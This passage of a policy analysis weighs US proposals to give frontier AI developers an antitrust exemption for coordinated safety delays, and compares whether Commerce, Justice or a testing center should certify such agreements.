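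On 23 July the same two members introduced the FRONTIER Act. It would let the Commerce Secretary issue an emergency order to suspend a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The bill would apply only to developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that Trahan was rewriting the bill so that stricter state laws would survive, but had not released the full revised text by late November.

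Some members of Congress would not choose Commerce. Crowell & Moring also describe a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public, and a plan by Representative Ted Lieu to let the Homeland Security Secretary order a shutdown. Senator Mark Warner, however, wants NIST to lead model testing.

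These proposals are weak evidence that Congress would trust Commerce as an antitrust certifier. Certifying a delay lets competitors restrain themselves in a way that somewhat hurts their customers, which is different from ordering a company to suspend a dangerous model. The two tasks need some of the same information, however. If Commerce could audit any large developer, it could test the model of a company that refused to join a coordinated delay. Under the center's voluntary agreements, that company can decline testing.

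### The argument over an exemption

Supporters of the Schiff–Banks bill talk mainly about foreign theft. One method is distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and uses the answers to train a cheaper copy. According to the sponsors' summary, Anthropic caught Chinese laboratories using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges. If Anthropic could tell Google which accounts to look for, Google might block the same attack sooner.

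Google endorsed the bill, along with several AI safety groups and software trade associations. Its policy chief, John Connell, said the bill would give companies clear rules for sharing threat intelligence and working together on standards and benchmarks. Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI said that with legal protection, companies would "lose the excuse for staying silent". These statements appear in a press release from Senator Adam Schiff's office, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), which lists coordinated delay among the protected activities. None of the sponsors or supporters quoted there mentions coordinated delay, so their endorsements are better evidence of support for sharing information than for delay.

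An article in Just Security, a national security publication, comes closer to defending delay. It argues that because a company may lose ground to competitors, it is under pressure to release more capable models, which leaves it less time to build safeguards and evaluate risks. A firm legal basis for collaboration would ease that pressure and help companies resist distillation.

Chris Lehane of OpenAI, who saw no need for an antitrust waiver, compared his company's safety talks with Anthropic and Google to cooperation among airlines. He said OpenAI would support the Senate talks and the Obernolte–Trahan proposals, or "whatever we can get through", NDTV Profit reported. OpenAI appears willing to accept more Commerce power over its models but doubtful that it needs antitrust protection to talk to its competitors.

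Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said he would be "deeply suspicious" of a request for an exemption. He thought the companies were "asking for barriers to entry", which he compared to digging a moat. His warning applies most clearly to expensive common tests, which a new company may be unable to afford. It applies less well to a temporary delay that binds only the companies that agree to it, because an outsider could use that time to catch up.

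Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Antitrust Division under President Biden, argued that companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products, and that genuine collaboration on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Mondaq also quotes Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, who said that existing laws already deal with "dangerous, unvetted or defective products". Kanter is probably right about most sharing of information on technical threats. But his argument doesn't show that a coordinated delay is legal, and the laws Khan mentioned wouldn't help a company that wants to wait but fears losing customers to one that won't.

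Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward, who heads the Antitrust Division, also thought existing law could accommodate safety cooperation. He offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern, and his department was considering new guidance. Guidance would not stop private lawsuits, though Mondaq notes that courts may find it persuasive.

Other critics doubt the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose their own structure for safety talks. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and smaller companies are similarly concerned that a waiver could strengthen the largest developers. The scope of the request is also in dispute. Amodei called for a narrow waiver, but Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption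 Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

None of these officials and companies named Commerce as the certifier in the statements reported. The bill's sponsors came closest when they listed Commerce's testing center among the bodies through which companies might share information or make agreements, along with an NSA center and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Under this plan, Commerce's center would host the companies' discussions but would not decide whether their agreement deserved protection.

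### One agreement under four arrangements

In a hypothetical case, three developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, sell most of the advanced models in the United States. They agree that an outside laboratory must test a model for 60 days before its release if the model can complete a simulated attack on a company network in more than half its attempts. Dogwood, a fourth developer, refuses to join.

If, for example, each 60-day wait costs customers $400 million and a serious attack would do $20 billion of damage, the delay breaks even if it lowers the chance of such an attack by two percentage points. Economists can estimate the cost of the delay, while engineers and security experts are better placed to estimate the change in risk, though their estimates would be uncertain. If the experts think the delay lowers the chance by anything from zero to five points, the decision may depend on whether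 Congress has told officials to approve or refuse in cases of doubt.

Officials would also have to ask whether a shorter wait would be enough. President Trump's June 2026 order suggests that developers give the government 30 days to review a model before release, according to Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*. If testers find nearly all serious weaknesses in that time, the other 30 days would be hard to justify.

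The table compares four ways to make the decision. For the first three, it assumes that Congress copies the export law's rules on lawsuits but adds a new test that lets officials consider safety.

| Arrangement | Who judges the risk | Who judges lost competition | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce alone | Commerce, using the center's tests | Commerce | People harmed by the decision can challenge it; those injured by the agreement can seek actual damages |
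| Commerce with Justice's concurrence | Commerce, subject to Justice's objection | Commerce and Justice | The same people |
| The center finds the facts and Justice decides | The center reports on the danger; Justice decides how much weight it deserves | Justice | The same people |
| Notice to Justice without certification | The companies, then a court if somebody sues | A court if somebody sues, but a successful defence makes the loss irrelevant | Justice can seek an injunction; injured parties can seek treble damages |

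If Commerce decided alone, it could use the center's tests and its knowledge of foreign competitors without waiting for another department, but nobody would correct its estimate of what customers lose. A customer or Dogwood could challenge a wrongful approval, and the developers could challenge a wrongful refusal. Either way, after the Chlor/Alkali case, a court would probably defer to a reasonable explanation. The future victims of an attack would not know they had an interest in the case. Commerce's duty to promote American AI makes it more likely to wrongly refuse this delay than to approve it too easily, and outsiders are less likely to notice a wrongful refusal.

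Requiring Justice's concurrence would help prevent wrongful approvals. Its economists might notice that Alder's older model would earn enough during the wait to make the delay commercially attractive, or that only one laboratory could run the test, at a price no new company could afford. But Justice could not reverse a wrongful refusal by Commerce. Commerce might reject the delay because of Chinese competition, and Justice might reject it because it limits output, without either having to show that the agreement did more harm than good overall.

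In the third arrangement, the center would report its findings and how sure it was of them, without recommending a decision. The findings would cover how often each model completed the simulated attack, with and without safeguards, and whether outside testers usually found serious weaknesses in the second month. The Justice Department would then estimate the loss to customers and decide under the test Congress had set.

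This arrangement would make mistaken refusals and mistaken approvals easier to find. If the center reported a large danger and Justice refused the agreement anyway, the developers could ask a court whether Justice had explained why. If the center found that the last 30 days added almost nothing, Dogwood could use that finding to challenge an approval. Unlike Commerce, Justice also isn't responsible for promoting AI exports.

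But the center could mislead Justice if officials in Commerce or the White House influenced its findings, so Justice would need the power to order a second test from an independent laboratory. Justice might also give safety too little weight, since its antitrust staff specialise in competition. Some experts doubt that the agency would do the job well. One, who told the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that a business review letter would suit the problem, added, "I only wish I had more confidence that today's antitrust agencies would perform better."

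Under the notice arrangement, which follows the Schiff–Banks bill, Alder, Birch and Cedar could start as soon as they sent their letter. No official could wrongly approve or refuse the agreement. A harmful delay would continue until Justice or an injured party sued, and the secrecy of the notice would make private suits less likely. A useful delay might never start, because the companies would risk an award of $1.2 billion, three times the customers' loss, for each delayed model. Nobody would record an abandoned agreement as a refusal, so Congress could not count how many useful agreements the law had failed to protect.

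For a coordinated delay, the third arrangement is the most likely to catch both mistakes. It may be unnecessarily slow for less restrictive agreements. If the three companies only wanted to warn each other about attacks on their models, notice would probably be enough, and for most purposes they might not need even that.

### Ninety days in a fast market

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in 2026 that models had held the lead on its capabilities index for a median of seven weeks. A certifier that took the export certificate's full 90 days, or nearly 13 weeks, would often finish after another model had overtaken the one in the application. Even the expedited procedure takes 45 days, a little over six weeks. Evidence about the most capable model can therefore become outdated quickly, although the index measures general ability rather than skill at cyberattacks, and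 an overtaken model can still be dangerous.

The invented agreement partly avoids this problem because it is a standing rule. Officials could certify it before any model reached the threshold, and the developers would not need a new decision for each release, though they would need one to change the threshold or lengthen the tests. The export law is a useful precedent for such changes because it makes an approved amendment effective from the date of the application. Under the same rule, Birch and Cedar could adopt a stricter threshold at once and be protected for the waiting period if officials later approved it. If officials refused, the companies would be liable for what they had done in the meantime.

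The seven-week figure also helps estimate the loss of competition. A 60-day wait is about eight and a half weeks, longer than the typical leader stays ahead. If Alder finished the world's best model and waited, Dogwood might release a better one before Alder could sell its own. Alder would have a strong reason to leave the agreement or persuade Dogwood to join. If Dogwood joined, the delay would do more for safety, but customers would have one fewer alternative.

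### Published reasons and expiry dates

Officials could publish a useful explanation without helping attackers. For the invented agreement, they could disclose the threshold, the length of the delay, the companies bound by it, the estimated cost to customers and how often the models succeeded. They could withhold the method of attack and the developers' business plans. Customers would then know that an agreement was delaying a product, and Dogwood could dispute the estimates.

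The statute would have to require both Justice and Commerce to give reasons, since Justice gave none in the Chlor/Alkali case. A signed opinion would take longer to write, but a court could review it, and later officials could use it to check whether the predicted benefits appeared.

An expiry date matters because the same threshold can affect more products over time. If only Alder's best model can complete the simulated attack in half its attempts, the agreement delays one product. If every new model can do so a year later, the agreement delays almost everything the companies release by 60 days. This could happen quickly, because the strongest American models have already completed most of the simulated attack used to test Kimi K3.

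A certificate might therefore last six months. To renew it, the developers should have to meet the same test again with new evidence, because officials may otherwise renew it to avoid admitting an earlier mistake. By then, records from actual use would be available. If the laboratory had tested five models and found every serious weakness within three weeks, the developers would struggle to defend a 60-day wait. But with such a short term, a small office could spend much of its time on renewals.

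### Recusal and protected staff

Recusal rules keep an official with a personal interest out of a case. Lau and colleagues report that House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions about chips. The investigation does not show that they did. But an agreement that slowed the training of new models could reduce demand for Nvidia's chips, so a certifier with similar family holdings could face the same doubt. To avoid that doubt, an official whose close family owned shares in an applicant or a major supplier could step aside and let a deputy decide.

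This would not work if the deputy still answered to the Secretary on the application, so Congress would have to forbid the Secretary from instructing the deputy or discussing it with him. Recusal also cannot remove the department's own interest in American AI, because the department would still have export targets to meet even if every Commerce official sold their shares.

A public record of contacts would help address pressure from applicants. According to Lau and colleagues, The New York Times found that Commerce agents had spent months investigating Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer suspected of smuggling, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure, and he may be right. A dated record of who called whom, and what they asked for, would make his account easier to check.

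To protect the center's staff from political pressure, Congress could give the director a fixed term and allow removal only for misconduct or serious neglect, as President Kennedy's plan did for the maritime commissioners. A future president might challenge that limit in court. Congress could also require the engineers who ran the tests to sign their findings and place them in the file. Their superiors could add a disagreement but not alter the findings.

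If the center's engineers found that a model completed the attack in eight of ten attempts, a political appointee could argue that real networks have better defences than the simulation. Justice and the court would see both the finding and the argument. The appointee could still influence the result by cutting the engineers' budget or assigning them to other work, so Congress would also need to fund the tests separately.

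### Court review

The export law's thirty-day deadline for challenging a decision could work for AI, but only if outsiders received enough information to decide whether to sue. A judge could examine secret test results privately and give the parties a summary. With only a summary, Dogwood would have a weaker case than with full access, but a stronger one than with no disclosure.

Congress would also have to settle how closely judges review a decision. The court of appeals' deference to Commerce in the Chlor/Alkali case suits a technical finding about what a model can do. A judge could examine more closely whether officials had considered a shorter delay, because that question requires less specialist knowledge and the developers have a reason to ask for more time than they need.

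Courts would find it difficult to review a certificate quickly. The Chlor/Alkali case took about two years from the lawsuit to the appeal decision. If a case over the hypothetical agreement took as long, the agreement would have been renewed three times, for six months each, before the case ended. Congress could set a deadline for the trial court and let judges suspend a certificate if a challenger showed that it was probably unlawful. Judges would also have to consider the risk of suspending it, because suspension could allow the early release of a dangerous model, which may be impossible to reverse.

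Courts would be least useful against a refusal that nobody challenged. Alder, Birch and Cedar might accept a refusal to avoid a public quarrel with the department that licenses exports. Each year, the Government Accountability Office could review all refused and withdrawn applications, including the center's findings. If one of the models later helped someone carry out a serious attack, the office's auditors could check whether officials had known of the danger when they refused the agreement.
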